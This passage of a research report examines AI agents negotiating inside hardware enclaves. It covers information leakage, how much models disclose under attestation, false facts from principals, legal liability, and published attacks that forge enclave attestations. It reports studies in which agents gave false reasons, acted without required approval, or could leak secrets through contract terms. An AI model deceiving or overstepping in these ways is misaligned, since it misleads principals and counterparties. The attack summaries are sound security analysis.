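A failed negotiation also reveals information. If the agents always agree when a price acceptable to both exists, a workshop with a limit of $100,000 learns from a failure that the seller wants more than that. A workshop allowed unlimited sessions could exploit this by starting with a limit of $51,000 and raising it by $2,000 after each failure. If the seller's agent always used its true minimum of $60,000, the sixth session would end in a sale at $60,500. The seller should therefore limit how many sessions it grants one buyer.

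Even a request to negotiate can reveal something. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) suggests that companies could use sealed talks to explore a takeover without news of it driving up the target's share price. But the target's owners would still know who had asked to meet.

A dishonest agent may also leak secrets through the terms of the agreement. The workshop's agent could propose a price of $80,000.60 to tell its owner that the seller's minimum is $60,000. An enclave that allowed only prices in whole thousands of dollars and a standard contract would limit how much an agent could leak this way.

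In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) address the more general problem that a language model in an enclave can repeat private inputs in its answers. They train the model to resist requests for secrets and add a monitor that rewrites any answer that still contains one. They report that this leaves negligible leakage and lowers the model's performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points. They tested it on questions about private documents, sets and databases, not on bargaining.

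The language models have to run inside the enclave too, or an outside provider could keep a copy of everything the agents said. Schlegel and Sun cite a measurement in which Nvidia's protected graphics processors slowed a model by no more than 7%, so the slowdown need not be a serious obstacle.

Deletion also makes it harder for a principal to supervise its own agent. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* found that an agreement doesn't prove that the agent represented its principal faithfully, and the workshop's owner could not check by reading a deleted transcript. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) instead keeps a tamper-evident log of the agent's decisions, but giving the owner that log would also reveal what the other side had said. As a compromise, a program inside the enclave could check the agent's conduct and report only whether it broke its instructions.

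Sealed agents can still be given false inputs. The buyer of an idea can examine the idea, but the workshop could still gain by telling its own agent that the machine is worth only $70,000. Sealing does help with documented facts. For instance, the seller's agent could show the rival's signed offer, including the bidder's name, without the workshop's owner ever seeing the name.

### Who gains from forgetting?

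People can't prove that they have forgotten something, so economists usually assume that negotiators remember everything. Before the work on sealed sales, *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) simulated a market in which agents inspect information for sale and forget what they don't buy, and *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) proposed that a capable model that keeps no memory could act as a trusted third party. Schlegel and Sun study the effects of forgetting more generally by imagining a pill that erases chosen memories.

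In one of their examples, a dealer sells something to the same customer on two days. Scaled up to machine prices, the customer would pay the same amount each day, anywhere from $0 to $100,000 with every figure equally likely, and supplying the item costs the dealer nothing. A dealer who remembers charges $30,000 on the first day. On the second day, the dealer charges $60,000 if the customer bought on the first and $30,000 if not. Customers foresee this, so those willing to pay between $30,000 and $60,000 wait for the second day. The dealer earns $45,000 on average over the two days. A dealer who forgets charges $50,000 each day and earns $50,000 on average over the two days.

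Forgetting benefits the dealer but lowers the customer's average gain from $32,500 to $25,000. Their combined gain also falls, from $77,500 to $75,000. A seller's offer to forget can therefore leave the buyer worse off.

### Revealing a secret only to the right program

An enclave can also make disclosure depend on how the other agent will use the information. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows why this matters, using the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. The first country offers the second a share without knowing whether the second's army is strong. If the army is strong, the second country could prevent the war by letting inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. The second country therefore refuses to let them in, and the two fight a war that both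 would rather avoid. Unraveling fails here because the second country can't prove its strength without also revealing its weak point.

The second country would disclose if it knew that the first would then offer a fair share and not exploit the weak point. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each party submits a program that reads the other's program before disclosing information or acting. They prove that such programs can support any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each party at least what it could expect if the others punished it. Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit doesn't apply because the parties in this model can prove their private information.

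Two programs that each wait for the other to disclose could wait forever. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each program simulates the other to see whether it would disclose and cooperate, then does the same. With a small probability *ε*, it discloses and cooperates without checking, which eventually ends the chain of simulations. An opponent can exploit this, but if *ε* is 1%, the opponent can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

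They suggest running copies of both agents in a "secure box" that deletes its contents if a copy tries to pass on something the other side's program refused to disclose. An enclave could serve as the box, but they describe the scheme as an ideal that no present institution or AI system meets. The theorem also allows many outcomes, so the parties still have to agree on one. For example, the workshop's program might disclose only to a seller that accepts $70,000, while the seller's program requires $90,000.

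### Do language models trust the enclave?

A sealed negotiation helps only if the agents share more than they would elsewhere. A language model can't directly detect what hardware it runs on, so it relies on evidence from its prompt and tools. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how ten models respond to such evidence. Each model played an inventor's agent and received one message from a buyer's agent asking for the full technical details. The prompt explained Stephenson and colleagues' argument for disclosing inside an enclave.

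In the prompt, Bottazzi and Park told the agent either that there was no enclave and messages might leak, or that it was running in an enclave. In two further versions, they also told it to call a tool that checked the attestation. The check passed in one version and failed in the other. They used ten inventions and ran each case five times, for 2,000 runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

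| Model | Told there is no enclave | Told there is one | Attestation passes | Attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 0.303 | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.587 | 0.894 | 0.926 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.307 | 0.528 | 0.791 | 0.067 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.640 | 0.091 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.211 | 0.250 | 0.126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.294 | 0.569 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
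| GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.750 | 0.219 | 0.009 |

Every model disclosed less when attestation failed than when it had only a claim that an enclave was in use. When attestation passed, seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety.

The second half of that conclusion is less certain. Only the two versions with a tool included an instruction to check the attestation before replying, so this extra task may also have changed the replies. With a passing attestation, at least half of the replies from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed nothing. The cleanest comparison is between passing and failing attestations, because only the tool's result differed. All ten models disclosed more when the attestation passed.

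Other results would worry an inventor. GPT-5.2 gave away more than half of the details even after a warning that messages might leak, and an unsupported claim that it was in an enclave raised its score to 0.894. A safer design would have ordinary code check the attestation and give the model the secret only if the check passed, though code can't make a cautious model speak freely.

The test used no real enclave or attestation. Each model wrote only one reply, so a low score may mean that it was holding details back for later in the talks, as a human negotiator might. Bottazzi and Park use disclosure as a measure of confidence in the enclave, but acknowledge that the two may not match for every model. If the test were run in a real sealed negotiation, nobody outside could read the replies to score them.

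Bottazzi and Park began this work after an experiment with the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and secretly plan their moves. They expected models to form more alliances if they could negotiate in sealed talks. Instead, the models formed fewer and weaker alliances, exchanged fewer messages and played more selfishly. The researchers suspect that the models didn't recognise that they were protected, but they give no figures for the comparison and didn't test that explanation within the game.

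### Early prototypes

Developers have built simple versions of parts of this. EigenCloud's *Five AI Agents That Can Prove They're Honest* (2026) describes Molt Negotiation, which won $10,000 in a contest that EigenCloud ran in February 2026 to promote its own enclave service. By the company's account, agents haggle without human help, an enclave hides each agent's strategy, and a blockchain escrow pays out when they agree. EigenCloud calls it a proof of concept. The project's developer said he had "vibe coded" it, which usually means that an AI wrote most of the code. A cautious user would want an independent review before trusting it with a secret.

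Molt Negotiation also keeps less secret than Stephenson and colleagues propose, because the offers are public. If the talks failed, the workshop could still estimate the seller's minimum from those offers.

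## What if a principal gives its honest agent false facts?

Agents that bargain inside one enclave still rely on what their principals told them beforehand. Suppose the seller of the milling machine uses an agent that never contradicts its file, and the seller proves this with an attestation report. The seller has no outside offer but writes in the file that a dealer has offered $85,000. The agent repeats this to the workshop in good faith, and every check on the agent passes.

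Systems that prove how an agent behaves aren't designed to detect false facts supplied by its principal. Jin and colleagues prove that a filter ran, but the agent behind the filter remains a private input. Duddu and He add a commitment to each party's input, which shows that the model used exactly that input but not that the input is accurate. The judge in *PieArena* treats each side's instructions as the only facts, so it would count a false claim as honest if the agent's instructions supported it. *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signing the replies of hosted language models, lists factual correctness among the things it does not prove.

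### How much an honest agent can add

An agent's statement is reliable only if the file its principal gave it is correct and the agent reports it faithfully. Suppose 15% of the facts in the file are false and the agent independently lies 20% of the time. If no lie happens to be true, 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, of its statements are true. An honesty policy that cuts lying to 1% raises this to 0.85 × 0.99, or 84%. Eliminating lying would raise it only to 85%, the share of facts in the file that are true.

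The share of false facts may also grow, because a principal gains more from a false file when people believe its agent. Matching a claimed $85,000 offer is the workshop's better choice only if more than one in four such claims is true. If only one seller in five has such an offer but every seller claims one, as in the cheap-talk example, the workshop ignores the claim and a liar gains nothing.

If every seller has an attested honest agent and, at first, an accurate file, all claims are true and the workshop matches them. A seller with no offer can then gain $5,000 by adding a false one to its file. Out of 100 sellers, 20 have real offers, and up to 60 of the other 80 could add a false one before the workshop had reason to stop matching. Most of the earlier lies would therefore return through the files.

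### The report that never reached the agent

The seller can also mislead by withholding information. Suppose an engineer has told the seller that the spindle bearing is cracked, but the seller never uploads the report for its agent. When the workshop asks about defects, the agent replies, "I have no record of any." This is true, but the workshop may take it to mean that the machine has no defects.

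Human agents have been in the same position. isurv's *Armstrong v Strain* describes an English bungalow on clay soil that kept shrinking, so builders had strengthened its foundations five times. The owner redecorated it and hired estate agents without telling them about this work. One agent honestly told a buyer that any building society would lend £1,200 on the bungalow. The buyers paid £2,400 and soon saw cracks.

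### Accepting only signed facts

The agent's program could refuse to state any fact unless someone in a position to know it has signed it. The bank would sign the balance, the dealer would sign its offer, and an engineer would sign the spindle test. For a fact that appears only on a website, the program could accept a web proof. The workshop would then depend on the signers, much as a buyer who pays by letter of credit depends on whoever issues the documents. As *AEX* notes about its own signatures, a proof from a malicious issuer shows only that the issuer signed.

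Signatures do little about omissions. The seller could commission two inspections and upload only the better report. Numbering the documents helps if one organisation keeps them all. Suppose the manufacturer services the machine and signs a log of numbered entries that includes their total. If the total is eight and the file contains only seven entries, the agent can see that one is missing. But the log would not include a visit from an engineer the seller hired privately.

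Some facts have no suitable signer. For example, the seller's staff may be the only people who know whether the machine jammed last week. An agent that could repeat only signed facts could not answer that question, even if the honest answer would help the seller.

### Saying where each fact came from

The agent could instead label each fact with its source, such as "bank-signed" or "told by my principal". *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) uses source labels to protect agents from planted instructions. Anything an agent derives from several inputs carries all their labels. Suppose the dealer has signed a bid of $78,000, and the seller says the dealer will also pay $7,000 for tooling. If the agent reports a total of $85,000, the label should show that part of the total rests on the seller's word.

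In that design, the agent's owner decides which sources to trust. The workshop has to decide for itself, because the seller is the source it suspects. Ordinary code should attach the labels, since a language model could attach the wrong one.

Suppose half of the facts in the file are signed and 1% of those are false, while 29% of the unsigned ones are false. The average is still 15%. If the agent lies 1% of the time, 98% of its signed statements and 70% of its unsigned ones are true. The workshop can use the labels to decide which statements deserve more trust, though labelling does not make any more of them true. Labels can hurt honest sellers who have no signed evidence, because the workshop may give little weight to anything marked "told by my principal".

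### An agent that questions its principal

Before repeating the seller's claims, a careful agent would ask it who made the offer, whether the offer is in writing, and whether anyone has inspected the machine in the past year and what they found. These questions would catch many innocent mistakes. They also make it harder to mislead by omission, because a seller that conceals an inspection by answering "Nobody has inspected it" has lied rather than kept quiet.

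A determined liar will answer questions smoothly, so the agent might also decline to repeat anything it can't support. Language models may not do this reliably. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company in which AI agents divided up work for four employees. Two employees had privately said they wanted to avoid the same colleague, and another agent kept asking for reasons. Nobody told the agents to deceive. Among the agents running on open-weight models, 135 pursued this wish, and 107 of those gave false reasons or presented a true consideration as if it were the real reason. In their private reasoning, agents often acknowledged evidence against a claim and still concluded that the claim was not false. A negotiating agent could rationalize its principal's unsupported claims in the same way.

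Agents may also fail to ask their principals. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which an agent can consult its principal by using one of its ten turns. The 17 models tested agreed to terms or shared protected documents without a required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes. Liu measured whether agents asked for permission, not whether they checked facts, but the result suggests that a fixed program, rather than the agent, should question the principal.

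The seller also has a reason to choose an agent that asks it no questions. The workshop can remove that choice by dealing only with agents whose measured program includes the interview. But the workshop can't make the seller give the agent access to the seller's email, where the engineer's report may be.

### A deposit and a later audit

Checking afterwards gives the seller a reason to write an accurate file. The seller places a deposit in escrow and agrees that an auditor may later check the facts its agent stated. The enclave publishes a commitment to the file before the talks, so the seller can't show the auditor a corrected version.

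Suppose a false offer gains the seller $5,000, and one sale in ten gets an audit. A caught seller returns the $5,000 and loses its deposit *D*. Lying then gains 0.9 × $5,000 on average and costs 0.1 × *D*, so it stops paying when *D* reaches $45,000. In general, for a gain *G* and an audit chance *p*, the deposit must be at least *G*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

More frequent audits allow a smaller deposit but cost more. The table is based on the assumptions that an audit costs $2,000, the deposit stays in escrow for 90 days, and the seller loses interest on it at 5% a year.

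| Chance of an audit | Smallest deposit | Lost interest | Average audit cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $45,000 | $555 | $200 | $755 |
| 18% | $22,800 | $281 | $360 | $641 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $62 | $1,000 | $1,062 |

The total is lowest at an audit chance of about 18%, but even then it is a lot to pay for protection against a $5,000 lie. The two sides would probably reserve this arrangement for larger deals. Alternatively, a seller with many sales could use one deposit for all of them, if the deposit were large enough to cover all the lies the seller might tell at the same time.

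These figures also assume that every audit finds the truth. If auditors detected only half of the lies, a 10% audit chance would require a deposit of $95,000. They might easily miss a report that the seller threw away, or accept a cousin's word that his offer was real. If 5% of an honest, careful seller's claims are wrong and the rules don't excuse errors, each claim costs the seller an average of $225 in lost deposits at the 10% audit rate.

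The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents that make decisions people can't interpret. A deposit partly avoids this problem because it gives the incentive to the owner who writes the file, and the auditor only needs to know whether the file was true.

### Lying through an innocent agent

A seller that invents an offer can't escape liability by having an honest agent pass it on. In *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952), Lord Justice Romer of the Court of Appeal endorsed the view that a principal is liable if he "fraudulently caused an innocent agent" to pass on a falsehood. Page's *The Law Of Contracts* describes a similar rule in American law, under which a principal may be liable for fraud if he authorises a statement but suppresses information that would have shown it to be false.

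The bungalow's buyers lost because they could not prove that anyone had been dishonest. The owner knew about the foundations but did not know what the agent was telling buyers, and the agent believed his own statement. The buyers argued that the law treats principal and agent as one person, so the court should add the owner's knowledge to the agent's words. The judges refused, agreeing with the trial judge, Devlin, that there was no way of "combining an innocent principal and agent so as to produce dishonesty".

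Devlin had written earlier that a principal's liability depends largely on why it kept quiet. A principal that withholds a fact in the hope that its agent will say something false is liable for fraud, whereas one that merely forgets to mention it may not be. The agent's interview is therefore useful evidence. If the seller had told its agent in a signed answer that nobody had inspected the machine, the seller could hardly claim later that it forgot to upload the inspection report.

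In England, someone who enters a contract because of the other party's false statement can usually claim damages under the Misrepresentation Act 1967 without proving fraud, unless that party had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true.

### False statements that bargainers tolerate

Some false entries in the file would probably have no legal consequences, because negotiators expect each other to exaggerate. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1 prohibits lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. But according to the official comment, reproduced in Kansas Courts' *Transactions with Persons other than Clients*, estimates of price or value and statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact.

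The association's ethics committee gave examples in its Formal Opinion 06-439. As McGuireWoods summarises it, a party may insist on $200 when it would accept $150, or overstate its confidence that it can find another supplier. But an employer's lawyer may not tell a union that a benefit will cost $100 per employee when the lawyer knows it will cost only $20, as quoted in *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (The Law for Lawyers Today, 2024).

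Indisputably's *Negotiation Ethics for Real World Interactions (Part II)* quotes the committee's warning that careless language can turn a bargaining position into a false factual claim. "We don't want to pay more than $75,000" states a position, but "Our owner has refused to approve more than $75,000" is a factual claim, and it is false if the owner never refused.

The table applies these conventions and the general law of misrepresentation to entries that either side might put in its agent's file. To claim damages, the listener would also need to have relied on the statement and lost money.

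| False or missing entry | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "The machine is worth only $70,000 to us" | Tolerated as an estimate of value |
| "We won't sell for less than $80,000" | Tolerated as a bargaining position |
| "We're confident we can find another machine" | Usually tolerated as exaggeration |
| "We have only $70,000 in the bank" | Potentially actionable |
| "A dealer has offered us $85,000" | Potentially actionable, as in the *Kabatchnick* case |
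| "The spindle passed its last test" | Potentially actionable |
| A defect report is missing | Often tolerated if the seller says nothing on the subject, but not if the omission makes another statement misleading |

On the outside offer, PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client’s “Bottom Line”* similarly says that lawyers negotiating a licence may not misrepresent the size of an offer. The last row follows the comment to *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* in the Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct. Lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer facts to the other side, but a partly true statement that misleads can be a misrepresentation.

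Rule 4.1 binds lawyers, not software or machine dealers, and it would not solve the problem even if it applied to them. The rule covers false statements, and also silence about a material fact when disclosure is necessary to avoid assisting a client's crime or fraud. But the State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* explains that the rule requires actual knowledge, so a lawyer who innocently repeated the seller's invented offer would be in the same position as the attested agent.

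### Recent legal writing on AI statements

Lawyers have begun to consider who is responsible for what an AI system says. The lawyer Mary Young wrote in May 2026 that autonomous AI systems fundamentally challenge concepts that English misrepresentation law relies on. New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* mentions her discussion of Air Canada, which was held responsible for its chatbot's false information despite the argument that the chatbot acted autonomously.

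In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that the Ministry of Justice supports, published a statement on liability for AI harms. The law firm Freshfields reports that liability for a false statement is more likely when a business presents a chatbot as speaking for it. Deceit is harder to establish. The statement covers harm that nobody intended, as 5RB's *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published* explains, so it mainly addresses AI systems that get something wrong by themselves. A seller that plants a false offer is an easier case, because the same person knows the truth and wants the workshop to believe the lie.

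The workshop can avoid arguments about intent by having the seller warrant the important facts in the contract. If the seller warrants that the spindle passed its last test, the workshop needs to prove only that it didn't. The workshop's agent should also look for a clause denying the seller's agent authority to make statements of fact, because the seller could later use that clause to disown what its agent said.

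## What do breaks of the hardware mean for these claims?

An honest agent with an accurate file still needs attestation from a chip, and that chip may be in the workshop's back room. Since September 2025, researchers have published several ways to make such chips leak secrets or sign false attestation reports. How much these attacks matter to the seller depends mainly on who holds the machine.

### What the chip makers promise

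Memory encryption stops some physical attacks, such as reading a stolen memory module. But Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that the threat models of both Intel and AMD explicitly exclude attackers who attach equipment to a running machine.

The companies kept to that position after researchers disclosed TEE.fail, a physical attack, in October 2025. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

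The companies rely on data centres to keep such attackers out. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes Google's armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. A workshop that runs its agent on its own server could attack that server without getting past any of these.

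### Attacks on the memory connection

In the physical attacks of 2025, researchers placed a device between a server's memory modules and their slots. The attacks exploit the fact that current server chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted version until the key changes.

Suppose an agent stores its latest offer at a fixed memory address. Someone watching the memory connection records the encrypted version while the agent is publicly offering $70,000. If the same encrypted version appears there an hour later, the observer knows the figure is $70,000 again without decrypting anything. With enough matches, the observer can build a dictionary of encrypted values and work out secrets the agent never announced, including cryptographic keys.

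*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that Intel's older design for personal computers resisted these attacks because its encryption changed with every write. Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons. The newer design raised the amount of memory a chip could encrypt from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it can't change the encryption in existing chips with a software update, so those chips will remain vulnerable.

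In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory. They built the equipment for the attack from second-hand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had the status "UpToDate", meaning that Intel's checks found nothing wrong with them. A workshop with such a key could sign a report stating that its server runs the published honest agent, even if the server has no enclave.

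The researchers also passed off an Nvidia attestation report from a different computer as their own. They told SecurityWeek that Nvidia's protection for graphics processors relies on the confidential virtual machine, so breaking the virtual machine's attestation breaks Nvidia's too. The workshop could therefore claim to be using a model that had passed an honesty test while running a different model.

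On AMD machines, the TEE.fail attack extracted signing keys from a cryptography library inside a confidential virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD's newest defence against this kind of attack was switched on at the time. If an agent's own private key leaked in this way, a doctored agent could use it to relay a genuine attestation report. According to the same article, there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

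Two slightly older attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, work on the previous generation of memory, DDR4. According to the forum post, WireTap costs under $1,000 and takes under 45 minutes, after which the researchers could forge reports for Intel's SGX. Battering RAM makes an unprotected address lead to the same place in memory as a protected one, so an attacker can use it to reach protected data.

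### Attacks that need only software

Several attacks published in 2026 need no physical access, so they fall within what AMD says its hardware should withstand. They require control of the hypervisor and, in some cases, the motherboard's firmware. A workshop controls both on its own server. It may also control both if it rents a whole physical server instead of a virtual machine, even in a well-guarded data centre.

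*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) and *BreakFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describe attacks that misconfigure the connections inside AMD's chips so that the security processor undermines its own protections. Both attacks can forge attestation reports. BreakFAST did so in every attempt on the two recent processor generations tested.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, attacked Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. Each chip contains a secret root seed and derives a different signing key for each firmware version by hashing the seed repeatedly, with more rounds for older versions. Because nobody can reverse a hash, someone who steals an old version's key can't compute a newer one. But Shen and Qin extracted the seed, which yields the keys for every version. The owner of such a chip could run outdated firmware and sign reports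 that list the latest version.

StackWarp, published in 2026, is an attack that can corrupt data inside a confidential virtual machine or redirect the program running there.

| Attack | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | Chip maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical, DDR4 memory | An Intel signing key and forged reports | Out of scope |
| Battering RAM | Physical, DDR4 memory | Secrets from protected memory | Out of scope |
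| TEE.fail | Physical, DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, forged Intel and Nvidia attestations, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Out of scope |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | Access to protected memory and forged AMD reports | AMD acknowledged the flaw |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Forged AMD reports and a debugging mode on protected machines | AMD accepted it as in scope and issued an advisory |
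| StackWarp | Software on the host | Control over a protected program's data or behaviour | AMD issued updates |
| Milan root seed | Hypervisor and stored firmware | The seed, and forged reports for any firmware version | AMD acknowledged the first of the two flaws involved and published a notice |

### Which claims survive?

A break that leaks an enclave's contents does different damage from one that lets someone forge its reports. If the workshop's agent runs on the workshop's own server, a leak reveals only what the workshop already knows. A leak is dangerous when a sealed negotiation runs on that server, because the enclave then also holds the seller's secrets. If the workshop learned that the seller would accept $60,000, it could offer $60,500 and refuse to go higher. A seller that gave in would get $19,500 less than from an even split.

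If the workshop can forge reports, they no longer prove any claim about what its program does. For example, it could forge a report that its agent cannot pay more than $65,000. If the seller believed it, the workshop would gain $15,000 compared with an even split, using equipment that costs less than $1,000 and can be reused in the next negotiation. A forged cap is also safer for the workshop than a real one, because its agent can still pay $80,000 if the seller holds out. If sellers believed such reports, many workshops with their own servers would have reason to forge them. The seller should therefore give a report from the workshop's own server little more weight than the workshop's word.

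Hardware breaks do not affect a range proof based on a bank's signature, because the proof relies on the bank's key and on mathematics. Even if the workshop broke open its own server, it could not prove that it has $150,000 in an account that holds $140,000.

| Evidence | If the enclave leaks | If someone can forge its reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bank-signed proof of funds | The exact balance may become known, but the proof is still sound | No effect |
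| Signed mandate | A thief with the agent's key could make deals within the limits | The seller can't tell whether several copies of the agent exist |
| Offer signed by a rival bidder | The bidder's name may become known | No effect |
| Balance or offer that an enclave read from a website | The login details may become known | Worthless |
| Honesty policy or test score | The agent's private file may become known | Worthless |
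| Commitment to walk away | The signing key may escape from the program that limits its use | Worthless |
| Sealed negotiation | Whoever runs the machine may learn both sides' limits | The other side may send its secrets to an unprotected machine |

A web proof in which the workshop's own agent witnesses the seller's session also remains reliable if the hardware is broken, since it needs no enclave. Negotiators therefore have a reason to prefer slower cryptographic methods for facts about money and offers, and to use enclaves only where nothing else works.

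### How valuable a secret can the hardware protect?

Stephenson and colleagues, who modelled the sealed sale of an idea, also estimated how valuable the idea can be before someone would break the hardware to steal it. They divide the secret idea among enclaves run by different companies, so that at least *k* companies must collude to recover it. Let *ω* be the secret's value, *p* the chance that anyone detects one company's break-in, and *C* what each company loses if the collusion is discovered.

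If each break-in is equally likely to come to light whatever happens to the others, all *k* stay hidden with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Each company then gets an equal share, *ω*/*k*. Otherwise each loses *C*. Colluding doesn't pay as long as

(1 − *p*)ᵏ × *ω*/*k* ≤ (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) × *C*.

Multiplying both sides by *k* and dividing by (1 − *p*)ᵏ gives the largest value that the arrangement can protect:

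*Φ* = *k*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)*C*/(1 − *p*)ᵏ.

The final formula is correct, but one line of the derivation in the paper's only posted version, from February 2025, uses the chance of detection where it should use the chance of escape. Solving that line as printed would give a limit of *kC* however small the risk of detection.

The result depends heavily on *p*. With three companies and a 50% chance of detecting each break-in, *Φ* is 21*C*. If the chance is 1%, *Φ* is only about 0.09*C*. The lower figure is more realistic for an owner who attacks its own machine, because nobody else needs to know about an attack in the workshop's back room. In a large data centre, according to the forum post, an attacker would have to get equipment past the guards and install it on a live system, and several people would know.

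Knowing the seller's minimum price is worth up to $20,000 to the workshop. The table shows how much a cheat would have to lose for this secret to be safe.

| Who runs the enclaves | Loss needed if *p* is 50% | Loss needed if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The workshop runs the only one | $20,000 | $1.98 million |
| The workshop runs all three | About $2,900 | About $653,000 |
| Three independent companies run one each | About $950 each | About $218,000 each |

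The middle row is higher than the formula gives because the workshop doesn't have to share the gain. No small firm would lose $653,000 over one dishonest purchase of a milling machine.

For large cloud companies, Stephenson and colleagues calculate a limit of about $1 billion. They assume that three of five companies would have to collude and that each would lose $7.5 billion in future profits if caught. They set *p* at only 0.5% but assume that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to detect. Without that last assumption, the limit would be about $340 million. They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc".

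### Proving where the machine is

Since nobody can repair the memory encryption in existing chips, the main defence is to show that no hostile party can reach the machine. An ordinary attestation report can't show this. Google, for example, publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and according to the forum post, anyone can run it on an Intel server in a basement and get a report that looks like one from Google's data centre.

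Rezabek and colleagues add evidence from a second chip, a trusted platform module (TPM), which records what software a machine has started. The cloud company issues this chip's certificate. Their method ties the TPM's record to the enclave's report, so the seller can check that both come from the same machine in that company's data centre. They built it for Intel processors on Google's cloud. It doesn't work on AMD processors because AMD's design doesn't yet record enough about running software. On rented physical servers, the seller can also use the method to check which hypervisor is running, which would make a software attack by the workshop harder.

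The seller then has to trust both the chip maker and the data centre, which Rezabek and colleagues treat as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". They argue that a cloud company that attacked its own customers would lose far more in reputation than it could gain. This argument is persuasive for an $80,000 machine, but less so if the cloud company is one of the bargainers or owns a share in one.

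A government might also be interested in a large contract. According to the forum post, a US national security letter can compel a company to hand over records and forbid it from telling the customer. A foreign firm bargaining against a government's favoured supplier might therefore not see a data centre in that government's country as neutral.

Amazon and Microsoft already sign statements that identify their clouds. At the time of the forum post, Google did not do this for ordinary confidential virtual machines, though it was reportedly working on it. Amazon's Nitro, which Jin and colleagues used to prove that a filter had run, doesn't encrypt memory the way Intel's and AMD's designs do, so a seller that relies on a Nitro report is trusting Amazon not to look at the data in memory.

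### Lists of approved processors

The seller can also keep a list of processors it knows are in safe places, and reject reports from all others. Each processor has a unique identifier, but somebody has to establish where it is. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of these locations and adds machines by majority vote. According to the forum post, only its most basic level was operating, in which people visit and confirm who controls the hardware. The seller must trust these witnesses, and someone could move the machine after they leave.

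Sakurai, who works for a company that specialises in this kind of hardware, proposes a simpler method called TEE Anchor. An organisation signs a certificate for the identifier of each processor it manages. The seller checks the usual attestation report, then checks that the identifier in it matches the one in the certificate. In tests, this added about five milliseconds. A key stolen from another machine doesn't help an attacker, because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to its own processor. The method covers Intel, AMD and Arm designs, whereas Intel's similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, covers only Intel's.

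Any organisation can issue such certificates, including the workshop, which has a reason to cheat. A valid certificate from the workshop would prove only that the server belongs to the workshop. TEE Anchor helps the seller if the certificate comes from a cloud company or bank with no stake in the deal, but the seller still has to trust that organisation's physical security and staff.

Second-hand hardware is also a risk. Someone could extract a processor's secrets and then sell the server to a respectable hosting company, which would certify it in good faith. Sakurai leaves such attacks out of scope but suggests that new owners reset what they can. A reset may not help if the attacker has a root seed like the one from AMD's Milan chips, because the seed is part of the chip.

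An honest workshop can avoid most of these problems by renting a virtual machine from an unrelated cloud company, which is cheap unless the machine has to run a large model. The seller therefore has reason to distrust a buyer that insists on using its own server.

### Several operators at once

Running the same program on machines with different operators makes its results more reliable. Suppose three companies each run the program that checks the agent's statements against its file. If one company tampers with its copy, the other two will give a different answer. The seller can notice tampering as long as one of the three is honest. This works for a fixed program, but language models often word their replies differently each time, so a mismatch between their replies would do little to prove tampering.

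Extra operators weaken secrecy. If all three machines hold the seller's minimum price, an attacker only has to break into the weakest one. Chuang and colleagues showed this on Secret Network, a blockchain whose machines all share one master key. By breaking into one machine, they could obtain the key that protected everybody's data. Splitting the secret into pieces, as Stephenson and colleagues propose, solves this problem, but it slows the computation and requires the seller to trust that the operators won't collude.

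Using chips from different makers adds little protection if the same party has physical access to all of them, since TEE.fail works against both Intel and AMD.

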